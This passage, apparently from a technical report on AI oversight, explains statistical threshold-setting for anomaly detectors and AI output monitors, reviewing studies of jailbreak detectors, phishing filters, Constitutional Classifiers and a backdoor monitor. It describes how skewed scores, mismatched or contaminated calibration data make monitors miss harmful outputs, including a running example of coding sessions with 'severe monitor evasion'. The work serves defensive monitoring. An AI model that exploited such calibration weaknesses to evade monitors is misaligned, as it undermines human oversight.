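The simplest remedy for skew is an empirical percentile. Cirfeta set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the 150,000 ordinary segments, which left 1,500 above it. This fixes the share flagged in the calibration sample but, as Cirfeta acknowledges, not the share flagged in new data. The conformal guarantee does cover new data that are exchangeable with the calibration sample, however skewed the scores are.

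Skew makes the threshold's position on the score scale unstable, because the few cases in a long tail lie far apart. With 100 normal outputs and a 1% target, the conformal rule puts the threshold at the largest score. If scores follow a standard normal curve, 90% of such samples give a threshold between 1.9 and 3.3. With the lognormal scores, the range is 6.6 to 27. Removing the highest-scoring case, perhaps because a reviewer reclassifies it as harmful, would typically lower the lognormal threshold from about 12 to about 8.

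The true FPR ranges from about 0.05% to 3% for both distributions because it depends only on ranks. The detection rate can fall more under skew. If most harmful outputs score around 15, raising the threshold from 7 to 27 takes detection from nearly all of them to almost none. With 1,000 calibration cases, the range of lognormal thresholds narrows to 8.6–12.8.

Hyndman and Frazier suggest using the empirical percentile when at least 10 calibration cases are expected to lie beyond the threshold. That takes 1,000 cases for a 1% target and 10,000 for 0.1%. With fewer cases, they recommend fitting a model to the tail.

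### Transforming the scores

If scores are lognormal, the operator can take logarithms, compute the mean plus three standard deviations, and convert the result back. Here the result on the log scale is 3, so the threshold is e³, or 20.1, and it flags 0.135% of normal cases as intended. Taking logs before choosing an empirical percentile makes no difference, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

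A log transform can overcorrect if the scores are skewed but not lognormal. For example, if the scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has a thinner tail than a lognormal, the correct threshold for a 1% target is 4.6. The normal rule applied to the logs gives 11.1, which only about 1 in 65,000 non-anomalous outputs exceeds. Reviewers might welcome having fewer flags and not notice that the monitor had become much less sensitive. Logs are also undefined for scores of zero, and adding a small constant to avoid this changes the shape of the distribution.

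The Box–Cox transform chooses the strength of the correction from the data. It replaces a positive score *s* with

(*s*^λ − 1)/λ, or log *s* when λ = 0

and the operator usually picks the λ that makes the transformed scores look most normal. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, mention an earlier anomaly detector that assumes normal data and recommends Box–Cox when the assumption fails. For exponential scores, the best λ is close to ¼. With λ = ¼, a 1% target gives a realised rate of 0.65%, which may be tolerable, but a 0.1% target gives 0.03%. Most of the data that determine λ come from the middle of the distribution, so a good overall fit says little about the far tail.

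### Adjusting the boxplot

Hubert and Vandervieren (2008), in *An adjusted boxplot for skewed distributions*, move the fences according to how skewed the data are. Their measure of skew, the medcouple (MC), compares pairs of scores on opposite sides of the median. For each pair, it takes how much further the upper score lies from the median than the lower one does, and divides this by the distance between the two scores. The medcouple is the median of these ratios. It is 0 for a symmetric distribution and positive when the right tail is longer. *RobPy* (2024), which describes a Python package for robust statistics, gives the fences for a medcouple of zero or more as

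lower fence = Q₁ − 1.5 e^(−4MC) × IQR

upper fence = Q₃ + 1.5 e^(3MC) × IQR

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the quartiles and IQR is the distance between them.

For the lognormal scores, the medcouple is about 0.40. The upper fence rises from 4.14 to 9.2, and the share of normal cases above it falls from 7.8% to 1.3%. The lower fence is 0.07, so the rule now also flags about the lowest 0.3% of scores. Together the two fences flag 1.7%, although Hubert and Vandervieren used simulations of moderately skewed distributions to tune the exponents to flag about 0.7%. The rule is useful for a quick look at the data, but an operator can't rely on it to achieve a target FPR.

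Cavus (2025), in *ggskewboxplots*, compared several such rules on samples of 20, 50 and 100 cases, across 2,401 combinations of skew and tail weight. The ordinary boxplot often flagged normal cases and missed planted outliers, and skew-adjusted versions did better. The results for the medcouple rule need some caution because the printed formula divides the gap between the medians of the upper and lower halves of the data by the interquartile range. Those two medians are the quartiles, so the formula gives 1 for any continuous distribution, skewed or not.

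### Fitting the tail

Sometimes the target is so strict that the right threshold probably lies beyond every calibration score. Siffer and colleagues describe how scientists faced this problem in the Netherlands after the North Sea flood of 1953, when they had to work out how high a dike must be for the sea to have only a tiny chance of topping it. Extreme value theory addresses such problems by modelling only the tail of the distribution.

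The usual method, called peaks over threshold, begins with a starting level *u*, such as the 90th or 98th percentile of the calibration scores. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high enough *u* approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

Pr(*S* − *u* > *y* | *S* > *u*) ≈ (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, a ξ of zero means an exponential tail, and a negative ξ means that scores have an upper limit. The operator estimates both numbers from the excesses, usually by maximum likelihood. If *N* of the *m* calibration scores exceed *u*, the threshold for a target FPR of α is

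*t* = *u* + (σ/ξ) × [(*N*/(*m*α))^ξ − 1]

or *u* + σ log(*N*/(*m*α)) when ξ is zero.

Suppose the operator has 500 lognormal scores and wants an FPR of 0.1%. The conformal rule can't supply a threshold because it needs at least 999 cases. Setting *u* at the 90th percentile, 3.60, leaves 50 excesses. The generalised Pareto distribution whose mean and variance match those of the true tail has ξ = 0.24 and σ = 2.14. It gives a threshold of 21.6, close to the correct 22.0.

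In practice, the operator has to estimate ξ and σ from those 50 excesses. The standard large-sample formula gives the threshold a standard error of about 7, so the estimate could easily be 15 or 28, which have true FPRs of about 0.3% and 0.04%. Tail fitting therefore provides a usable estimate where the percentile rule provides none, but without a distribution-free guarantee.

Extrapolating from a fitted curve also assumes that the tail continues in the same way beyond the data. If 0.2% of normal outputs are of a rare harmless type that scores around 50, a sample of 500 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The curve could then fit the observed excesses perfectly, but the monitor would flag all of these outputs and have an FPR about three times the target. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* makes the related point that the quality of the fit determines how far we can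 trust an extrapolation. A good fit is necessary, but it can't reveal a kind of output that is missing from the sample.

A high *u* leaves too few excesses for a stable estimate, while a low one includes scores that don't belong to the tail, as *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) describes. Siffer and colleagues use the 98th percentile of about 1,000 starting values, which leaves only about 20 excesses. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) also uses the 98th percentile but requires at least 30 excesses, which takes about 1,500 scores. Its target is 1%, so about 15 of those scores should lie beyond the final threshold, enough for an empirical percentile by Hyndman and Frazier's guideline. Tail fitting gains little in such cases. In 29,240 French mortality figures,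 Hyndman and Frazier flagged 309 anomalies with the fitted tail and 287 with the empirical percentile, in exactly the same years.

Siffer and colleagues extended the method to continuous streams of data with an algorithm called SPOT. It flags any score above the current threshold and leaves it out of later calculations. If a score falls between *u* and the threshold, SPOT adds it to the excesses and fits the tail again. The researchers tested the threshold's accuracy on 15,000 values of normally distributed noise with a 0.1% target. The error shrank as data accumulated, and the size of the starting batch eventually made little difference. However, normal noise is an easy test because it lacks the heavy tails that make ξ harder to estimate.

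On real network traffic, SPOT detected 86% of attacks with a false positive rate below 4%, although its target was 0.01%. This doesn't show whether the fitted tail met its target, because the target applied to 50-millisecond windows, whereas the researchers flagged every network flow in a suspicious window and counted false positives among individual flows.

A related method, block maxima, fits a distribution to the highest score in each block of data. For a monitor that raises alarms per task, each block can be one task, so the fitted distribution describes the maximum score that triggers the alarm. *FourStat* (2026) includes block maxima among its thresholding rules, alongside peaks over threshold, quantiles, and the mean and standard deviation.

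Both methods work poorly with a language model that rates outputs from 0 to 1 using ten or so round numbers, because the fitted curves assume continuous scores. The formula may even give a threshold above 1, so the monitor would never flag anything. With any type of score, the threshold can end up above the scores of most anomalies, which sharply lowers the detection rate. *Bounded AUKS* (2026), which fits a tail above the 90th percentile because extreme empirical percentiles are unstable, calls this a "recall cliff".

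## What a narrow reference sample does to the threshold

The percentile rule and the fitted tail both assume that normal outputs in deployment score like those in the calibration sample. Operators often calibrate on whatever harmless data they can get, such as a published set of instructions, which can break this assumption. The threshold still flags the intended share of the reference population but may flag a very different share of normal outputs in deployment.

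### How a mismatch changes the false-positive rate

The operator picks the score *t* that a share α of the reference population exceeds. The realised false-positive rate is then

realised FPR = Pr(*S* > *t*)

where *S* is the score of a normal case in deployment. If scores follow a bell curve in both populations, this becomes

realised FPR = 1 − Φ((*z* − *d*)/*k*)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and the threshold lies *z* reference standard deviations above the reference mean, with *z* = 2.33 for a 1% target. The deployment mean lies *d* reference standard deviations above the reference mean, and the deployment standard deviation is *k* times the reference standard deviation.

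| Scores of normal cases in deployment | 5% target | 1% target | 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the reference population | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Mean 0.5 standard deviations higher | 12.6% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Mean 1 standard deviation higher | 26% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Same mean, 1.5 times the spread | 13.6% | 6.0% | 2.0% |

Two bell curves half a standard deviation apart share 80% of their area, so someone comparing histograms could easily mistake them for the same curve. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, that shift would give reviewers about 34,000 false flags a day instead of 10,000 in the running example of a million daily outputs. A wider spread is even easier to miss, because the average score stays the same. The relative increase in false positives is larger for stricter targets. A shift of one standard deviation multiplies the false-positive rate by about 5 at a 5% target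 and by 18 at a 0.1% target.

Collecting more cases from the same source doesn't help, and can cause more normal cases to be flagged. With 299 cases, the threshold that gives 95% confidence in a 1% rate has on average 0.33% of the reference population above it, compared with 0.5% for 1,000 cases. After a shift of one standard deviation, thresholds at those points flag 4.3% and 5.8% of normal cases. As the sample grows and the safety margin shrinks, the share of normal cases flagged rises towards 9.2%.

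Often the sample simply lacks some kind of output. If that kind makes up a share *w* of normal outputs in deployment, the monitor flags a share *q* of it, and the other outputs match the sample, then

realised FPR = (1 − *w*)α + *wq*

Suppose an operator sets the threshold to flag 1% of normal outputs, but the calibration sample contains no long coding tasks, which make up a tenth of the assistant's normal outputs. If the monitor flags 21% of those tasks and 1% of other normal outputs, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21%, or 3%, and coding tasks produce 70% of the false alarms.

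### Healthy volunteers and hospital patients

A well-known example from medicine is troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Doctors use it to diagnose heart attacks, and the usual upper limit is the 99th percentile of healthy people, so the target flag rate is 1%. Mariathas and colleagues (2019), in *True 99th centile of high sensitivity cardiac troponin for hospital patients*, measured troponin in 20,000 consecutive patients having blood tests for any reason at an English hospital. They found that 5.4% of the patients exceeded the manufacturer's limit of 40 ng/L.

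Only 122 of the 20,000 patients were diagnosed with a heart attack. The researchers removed them and another 1,707 whose doctors had asked for a troponin test. Among the remaining 18,171, the 99th percentile for troponin was 189 ng/L, nearly five times the manufacturer's limit. It was 65 ng/L for outpatients and 563 ng/L for inpatients. In critical care, 39% of patients were above the manufacturer's limit.

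Raising the limit to 189 isn't obviously right, because it would miss some real heart attacks, and many of the patients with high results had illnesses that do strain the heart. A doctor in an emergency department wants to compare a patient with people who are ill but not having a heart attack, and the volunteers were healthy. Someone calibrating a monitor must likewise choose between tidy, obviously harmless examples and the messy but harmless requests that users really make.

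### Harmful cases in the sample

A reference sample can also push the threshold too high if it contains unlabelled harmful cases, as in the earlier example of coding sessions. The effect grows quickly as their share of the sample rises. Suppose normal scores follow a standard normal curve, and harmful scores follow the same curve shifted up by three standard deviations. The operator wants a 1% false-positive rate, so they set the threshold at the 99th percentile of a large sample.

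| Harmful share of the calibration sample | Threshold | Realised FPR | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.33 | 1% | 75% |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.4% | 63% |
| 2% | 3.11 | 0.09% | 45% |
| 5% | 3.85 | 0.006% | 20% |

The coding sessions, 1.9% of which contain severe monitor evasion, would be close to the third row. The false alarms nearly disappear, so reviewers have little reason to suspect a problem and may well conclude that the monitor is working better than expected.

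Calibrating on cases that look more suspicious than ordinary traffic has a similar effect. If scores for both normal and harmful cases are half a standard deviation lower in deployment than in the sample, the threshold of 2.33 flags only 0.24% of normal cases and 57% of harmful ones. A threshold calibrated on deployment traffic would flag 75% of harmful cases.

An operator who screens the sample for harmful cases can therefore remove too few cases or too many. Harmful cases left in the sample raise the threshold. Removing everything that looks odd also removes unusual but harmless cases, which lowers the threshold and brings back the excess false alarms.

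### Curated prompts and real users

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how much this problem affects five detectors of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. The detectors score prompts, but they set thresholds the same way output monitors do. Four use signals from inside the model. MTK compares a prompt's internal representation with those of known harmless and malicious prompts, layer by layer. GradSafe compares gradients, HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states, and the fourth is a linear probe. The fifth, a baseline, uses only perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is.

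The researchers ran each detector on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, with jailbreaks from twelve families. They set thresholds for a nominal 5% false positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. Then they counted how many harmless prompts each threshold flagged among 500 test prompts from each of two collections of real users' prompts, ToxicChat and WildChat.

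On Dolly prompts held back from calibration, MTK's false-positive rate stayed close to 5%. On ToxicChat it ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. The other detectors mostly overran too:

| Detector | False-positive rate on ToxicChat, calibrated on Dolly | Mean detection rate after recalibrating on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6–27.2% | 55–74% |
| Linear probe | 12.4–19.8% | 40–71% |
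| GradSafe | 7.8–30.4% | 35–70% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6–9.8% | 9–53% |
| Perplexity | 12.2–17.4% | 12–25% |

Each range covers the four models, and the detection rates are averages over the twelve families. The table doesn't show which detector is best, because the researchers had to adapt GradSafe to three of the models and HiddenDetect to their setup. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%.

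With only 200 calibration prompts, some overrun would occur by chance. The researchers calculated that chance alone should rarely push the measured rate above about 9%, and most combinations were still above that after a correction for testing many at once. When they recalibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly one, the false-positive rate was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the source of the prompts mattered as well as their number. Thresholds set on one collection of real prompts also transferred to the other better than the Dolly thresholds did, though imperfectly.

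The scoring references are part of the explanation. MTK's 800 harmless references include 300 Dolly prompts, and the linear probe was trained on the same 800. The researchers removed duplicates, so no calibration prompt was also a reference, but prompts from the same collection still resemble each other and get low scores. The references can't explain everything, because the perplexity baseline doesn't use them and still flagged 12% to 17% of harmless ToxicChat prompts.

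Some of the apparent false alarms could also be real attacks, since an automatic process labelled the WildChat prompts as harmless. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. A bigger limitation is that all four models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. The figures are good evidence that thresholds fail to carry over, but weak evidence of how large the error would be on current systems.

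### What recalibration reveals about detection

When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on ToxicChat instead, its false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%, but detection rates fell. The linear probe's average dropped from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. The earlier, higher rates came from thresholds that also flagged 16% to 20% of harmless prompts, so the detectors could not have achieved them at a 5% false-positive rate even before recalibration.

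HiddenDetect on Mistral shows the opposite error, in which the curated Dolly prompts made the threshold too strict. That threshold flagged 2.6% of harmless ToxicChat prompts and caught only 4% of attacks. Recalibrating raised detection to 9%, but the detector would be of little use at either setting.

Results also differ widely between types of attack, which the averages don't show. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for one suffix-based family but caught only 0.2% of its prompts at the recalibrated threshold. On Llama-2, the AUROC was 0.942 and the detection rate was 11.4%. This family's scores are bunched just below the threshold, so moving the threshold slightly changes the detection rate a lot. On Llama-2, allowing a false-positive rate of 7.6% instead of 5.4% raised the detection rate from 11.4% to 100%.

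This explains how a badly calibrated detector can look excellent in a published test. The share of harmless prompts above the threshold may exceed the target by only a few percentage points, yet that excess can determine whether the detector catches a whole family of attacks. Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 had at least one attack family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20% at the 5% target. At a 1% target, no internal detector caught more than 42% of attacks, averaged over the families.

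### Replacing the scoring references

A narrow set of scoring references causes a different problem, as the same study showed with MTK. The detector's reference bank contains 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts, and 600 of the malicious ones come from a single dataset. The researchers replaced 200 of those 600 with prompts resembling the suffix-based family, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with other prompts from the original dataset. They refitted the detector and recalibrated the threshold each time, and averaged the results over three banks.

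| Model | Suffix-based family, original bank | After ordinary replacement | After adding similar attacks | Other eleven families, original bank | After adding similar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4% | 0% | 71% | 61% | 56% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 79% | 73% |
| Mistral | 44% | 36% | 32% | 47% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 1% | 1% | 100% | 56% | 49% |

All the figures are detection rates at a 5% target. On three models, adding similar examples let the detector catch most or all of the family it had missed, while detection of the other families fell modestly. On Mistral, detection fell for that family and collapsed for the others. The researchers explain that MTK flags prompts whose rankings depart from the pattern it has learned for harmless ones, so adding more malicious examples doesn't necessarily make malicious prompts score higher.

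Even when only the random draw of the bank changed and the test prompts stayed the same, Mistral's detection rate for the suffix-based family varied from 0% to 100%. The published configurations seem to have been lucky draws. Tehabsim and colleagues compared the random seed in each release with about 50 others, and the released seed ranked first by average AUROC for three models and second for the fourth. They don't speculate about how the developers chose the seeds.

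An operator could not have repaired these gaps by finding better calibration data, because every row in the table already has a recalibrated threshold.

### Legitimate mail from somewhere else

The overrun is larger in phishing detection. Privacy rules often stop an organisation from collecting its own labelled legitimate mail, so it calibrates on public collections. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) trained and calibrated several detectors on older public mail, with a target false-positive rate of 1%, then tested them on DataPhish 2025, a recent collection of emails written by people and language models.

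A classifier based on word frequencies flagged 22.9% of the legitimate test emails, and one based on embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) flagged 20.2%. At either rate, a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get over 2,000 false alarms a day instead of 100.

The researchers also tried setting the threshold at the highest score among the roughly 409 legitimate calibration emails. If those emails had been independent draws from the legitimate mail in the test, we could have been over 98% confident that a detector would flag less than 1% of that mail. The best trained detector flagged 8.9% of it.

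The detectors ranked the new emails well. With a threshold chosen on DataPhish itself to give a 1% false-positive rate, the two classifiers caught 66% and 68% of the phishing, though a real organisation couldn't set that threshold without labels. The new style of attack didn't cause the problem either. When the researchers kept the legitimate mail the same and switched the phishing from human-written to machine-written, no detector flagged more than 1.2% of legitimate mail on average.

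How much of the variety in real mail the calibration sample covered made a great difference:

| Source of legitimate calibration mail | Calibration emails | Word-frequency classifier, realised FPR | Embedding classifier, realised FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEAS, broad mailing-list traffic | 400 | 8.8% | 10.6% |
| SpamAssassin, older public mail | 409 | 22.9% | 20.2% |
| Ling-Spam, one academic mailing list | 240 | 71.7% | 93.6% |

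CEAS and SpamAssassin supplied nearly the same number of emails, but one produced half as many false alarms as the other, so sample size doesn't explain the difference. Ling-Spam supplied fewer, but chance error in a sample of 240 can't turn a 1% false alarm target into a 94% rate. Its harmless emails all came from one academic list, and a detector with no other examples of harmless mail flags almost all other mail as anomalous.

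DataPhish is an unusual proxy for an organisation's inbox because it includes three language-model rewrites of each original email. Hakim and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only the older collections, with the same phishing emails throughout. In four of the six pairings, even the better of the two classifiers flagged between 7.6% and 58.4% of legitimate mail. The other two pairings, both calibrated on CEAS, had no overrun. Calibrating on DataPhish and testing on the older collections also caused no overrun on average, so a threshold can work when transferred from one collection to another but fail when the two are swapped.

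The researchers' own detector, CyberCane, scores an email mainly by its similarity to known phishing. Legitimate mail affects only the threshold, not the score. Calibrated on SpamAssassin, CyberCane had a false-positive rate of 5.4% and caught 86% of the phishing. The classifiers in the table caught 98% or more, but with roughly four times as many false alarms. When calibrated on Ling-Spam, CyberCane flagged 26.9% of legitimate mail. Leaving normal cases out of the score therefore reduces the detector's dependence on a narrow sample but doesn't remove it.

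One of the study's failed experiments suggests that harmful cases among the scoring references can weaken detection. The researchers adjusted each email's score by subtracting its average similarity to unlabelled mail from the same source. With CEAS calibration, detection fell from 82% to 53% and false alarms rose from 2.2% to 3.3%. They suspect that the unlabelled mail contained phishing, in which case the adjustment would have removed part of the signal it was meant to sharpen.

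### When the average hides a group

A calibration sample can match overall traffic well and still be wrong for some users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic trained to block information about chemical weapons. The developers chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreak attempts within set limits on false positives. These limits included flagging at most 5% of single-turn WildChat prompts and increasing false positives by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a collection of difficult harmless prompts. On 5,000 real conversations with Claude, the classifiers increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

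The flag rate on chemistry questions depended heavily on difficulty. The classifiers flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level one. Few people ask a chatbot GPQA questions, so the researchers also tested 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat. The model alone refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the share they added on general traffic.

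Sharma and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifiers' limited understanding of advanced chemistry. Their evidence is that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions at the same detection rate. That suggests the classifiers ranked these questions poorly against attacks, so adding graduate-level chemistry to the calibration sample would have raised the threshold and let more attacks through. But general prompts contain little advanced chemistry, so thresholds set on them could meet the limits on average and still flag a chemist's harmless questions much more often than other people's.

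The successor system has far fewer false alarms overall. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calibrated several of their classifiers to refuse or flag 0.1% of WildChat. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial that ran alongside the deployed model. Even with an average that low, flag rates could still differ greatly between groups. If 1 exchange in 1,000 involved graduate-level chemistry and the system flagged 26% of those, they would add 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate, about half of all flags.

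The same issue arises in monitors that score outputs. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger activates. The monitor uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and the main model accepts or rejects each token. An unusually low acceptance rate suggests that the main model's behaviour differs from what the small model predicts.

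On harmless requests, the average acceptance rate was 0.83 for maths problems and about 0.68 for summaries, where a model has many reasonable ways to continue. A threshold calibrated on maths would tend to flag too many summaries, and one calibrated on summaries would be too lenient for maths. The AUROC was 1.000 for maths, 0.979 for chat and 0.965 for code, so the main difficulty for these tasks is placing the threshold. For summaries it was 0.874, so some backdoored outputs would be hard to tell from harmless ones even with a threshold calibrated on summaries.

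### When the reference population consists of models

Sometimes researchers want to know whether a whole model behaves abnormally, for example whether it gives in to pressure more readily than other models. The reference population then consists of models, each counting as one case. Jeong (2026), in *Model Medicine*, proposes diagnosing AI systems as a doctor diagnoses patients, and argues that researchers still lack a systematic classification of what can go wrong in these systems. Diagnosis also requires a range of normal behaviour for comparison.

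Building such a range is difficult because few models are independent. A handful of companies produce most of the widely used models. Models from one company often share training data and methods, and developers also train models on outputs from each other's models. Ten versions of one model may therefore provide little more information than a single version, much as 300 outputs from 30 tasks can amount to only 30 independent cases.

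*MTI* (Jeong, 2026) provides a first baseline by profiling ten small models from six organisations on four traits: how much their behaviour varies with context, how far they comply with instructions and pressure, how sociable they are, and how well they withstand stress. It measures what models do in set scenarios because their answers to personality questionnaires often don't match their behaviour.

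Ten models are enough to show that models differ, but too few to set a percentile limit. Under the conformal rule, setting a limit that 5% of models exceed requires at least 19 reference models, and being 95% confident in that limit requires 59. If each organisation counts as one independent case, the baseline has only six cases.

The choice of models also matters. Nine of the ten had been trained to follow instructions. The tenth, a base model without that training, was a consistent outlier, so including it would widen the normal range. Jeong also ran every model with its default system prompt and with randomness switched off. The framework treats a model with a different system prompt as a different agent, so the baseline describes models in their plainest configuration, not the agents that companies deploy.

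*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) has a larger sample, covering 22 models and 11 psychological questionnaires, with repeated runs at several levels of randomness and 9,642 test records in total. Repeating a test shows how consistently a model answers but does not add to the number of models. Twenty-two models are just enough for a 5% limit under the conformal rule, if they are exchangeable with the model under test. They come from eight developers, and a model from a new developer may well not be exchangeable with them.

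A range built from models also goes out of date quickly. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) calls a population of models "very volatile" as a reference point and measures abilities against people instead. Human samples can be large. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares models' personality scores with the middle 95% of scores from 603,322 people who completed the same kind of questionnaire.

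With that many respondents, sampling error in the limits is negligible, but we still can't tell from the comparison whether a model is unusual among models. If training makes nearly all assistants extremely agreeable, they could all fall outside the human range without any of them being faulty, and a model that had become hostile might fall well inside it.

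## Correcting for a mismatch between reference data and deployment

An operator who finds that harmless outputs in deployment score differently from those in the calibration sample can draw a new sample, reweight the old one, set separate thresholds for different kinds of output, or keep updating the threshold. All of these require some information about deployment, such as the mix of tasks, or labels for a few outputs. Rescaling the scores requires no such information, but it rarely helps.

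### Rescaling the scores

In their phishing study, Bista and colleagues compared the conformal rule with two standard ways of making a classifier's probabilities more accurate. Temperature scaling divides the classifier's raw score by a constant, and isotonic regression passes the scores through a rising step function fitted to labelled data. Neither can move one email above another in the ranking. With the coarse scores from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, both methods gave the same false-positive rate as the unscaled threshold, which was above the 1% target.

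The researchers also fine-tuned BERT, a smaller and older language model whose scores took 1,176 different values. Temperature scaling again changed nothing. Isotonic regression raised the false-positive rate from 0.8% to 1.3%, while the conformal rule lowered it from 0.8% to 0.6%. If 2% of emails were phishing, the conformal rule would produce 58 false alarms per 10,000 emails instead of 83.

The conformal rule doesn't correct for mismatch either. Bista and colleagues note that its false positive rate can exceed the target by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of normal cases in calibration and in deployment, which is the share of the two distributions that doesn't overlap. Two bell curves half a standard deviation apart differ by 20%, so the bound for a 1% target is 21%, although the actual rate is only 3.4%. Such a loose bound doesn't help much in choosing a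 threshold. For lasting mismatch, Bista and colleagues recommend weighted, stratified or adaptive methods, but they didn't test them.

### Recalibrating on deployment traffic

The most direct correction is to draw a new calibration sample from deployment. The operator then has to decide which outputs count as normal. Bista and colleagues point out that emails are confirmed as legitimate through automatic clearance, analysts' reviews or customers' reports, and that each route selects different emails, so the confirmed emails are not a random sample. They suggest matching the sample to deployment on features that affect the score, such as the share of emails with full headers.

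Automatic clearance is particularly risky. Suppose an operator recalibrates each month using only outputs that the monitor didn't flag. A 1% threshold has already removed the top 1% of normal outputs, so the next threshold cuts off the top 1% of what remains, and the true FPR rises to 1.99%. After ten recalibrations it would be 10.5%, even if the traffic never changed. To avoid this, the operator has to return flagged outputs to the sample when reviewers find them harmless.

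Using all the traffic avoids that bias but lets harmful outputs into the sample. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, work out how this affects the conformal rule. If the sample has *n*₀ normal and *n*₁ anomalous cases, and a share *G* of the anomalous ones score at or below the threshold on average, then

realised FPR ≤ α − (*n*₁/(*n*₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − *G*)

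Anomalies usually score high, which makes *G* small and pushes the FPR below the target. If the detector is so poor that every anomaly scores low, *G* is 1 and the FPR can slightly exceed the target. With 5% contamination and a 1% target, the FPR is at most about 1.05%.

A contaminated sample causes the monitor to miss anomalies. An operator might try to correct this by deleting the highest-scoring cases without checking them. Bashari and colleagues compared this method with labelling only the 50 highest-scoring cases and deleting those that were anomalous. They used six image datasets and a target false positive rate of 1%. When deleting without checking, they removed exactly as many cases as there were anomalies in the sample.

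| Treatment of the sample | FPR with 1% contamination | FPR with 3% | FPR with 5% | Detection with 5% contamination, relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| Delete the top scores unchecked | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| Label the top 50, delete the anomalies | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| Delete every anomaly | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 2.0 |

Deleting reference cases without checking them caught the most anomalies, but only because the resulting threshold flagged several times as many normal cases as intended. Labelling 50 cases gave most of the benefit of a perfectly clean sample. Labelling 50 randomly chosen cases instead, and calibrating on the normal ones among them, caught no anomalies because that is too few cases to set a threshold that flags 1% of normal cases.

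In the earlier example, where harmful scores are three standard deviations above normal ones, the threshold for a 1% target catches 45% of harmful cases when the reference data have 2% contamination. Labelling the 50 highest-scoring cases in a sample of 5,000 would identify about 46 harmful ones. Removing those 46 lowers the threshold enough to catch 68% of harmful cases, compared with 75% for a clean sample. The theory covers labelling at most a share α of the cases, which is 1% here, so labelling 50 requires a sample of about 5,000. Bashari and colleagues found that exceeding this limit did no harm on the dataset where they tried it.

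This approach depends on reviewers recognising harm. It also works less well when the detector was trained on contaminated data, because fewer of the anomalies then appear among the top scores.

### Using a known limit on contamination

Sometimes the operator can't label any traffic but has a rough idea of how much of it is harmful. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) shows how to set a threshold from a clean sample, a sample of unlabelled traffic, and an upper limit *c* on the share of the traffic that is anomalous. Its example is a survey of freshwater insects, where scientists have a clean collection of known species and can estimate what share of a new catch will belong to other species.

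Let *N*(*x*) be the share of the clean sample that scores at or below *x*, and *M*(*x*) the same share for the traffic. The traffic is a mixture of normal and anomalous cases, so subtracting the normal part leaves an estimate for the anomalous cases:

*H*(*x*) = [*M*(*x*) − (1 − *c*)*N*(*x*)] / *c*

Suppose 10% of the traffic is anomalous (*c* = 0.1), and 98% of the clean sample and 92% of the traffic score at or below a candidate threshold. Then *H* is (0.92 − 0.9 × 0.98)/0.1, so the monitor would miss 38% of anomalies. The method chooses the highest threshold that keeps the estimated miss rate within a chosen limit, such as 5%. Unlike the conformal rule, it controls the detection rate and not the FPR, which ranged from 3.6% to 26.9% on six standard datasets.

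The method needs a great deal of data when harm is rare, because dividing by *c* magnifies every error in *M* and *N*. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is within 5 percentage points of the chosen limit, the formula from Liu and colleagues requires this many cases in each of the two samples:

| Harmful share of traffic | Cases needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 10% | 315,000 |
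| 1.9%, as for severe monitor evasion in coding sessions | 9.5 million |
| 0.01%, as in the running example | 350 billion |

The assistant in the running example would need over 900 years to produce that last sample at a million outputs a day. The researchers found the formula fairly loose, so smaller samples can work, but thresholds often missed too many anomalies when both *c* and the sample were small.

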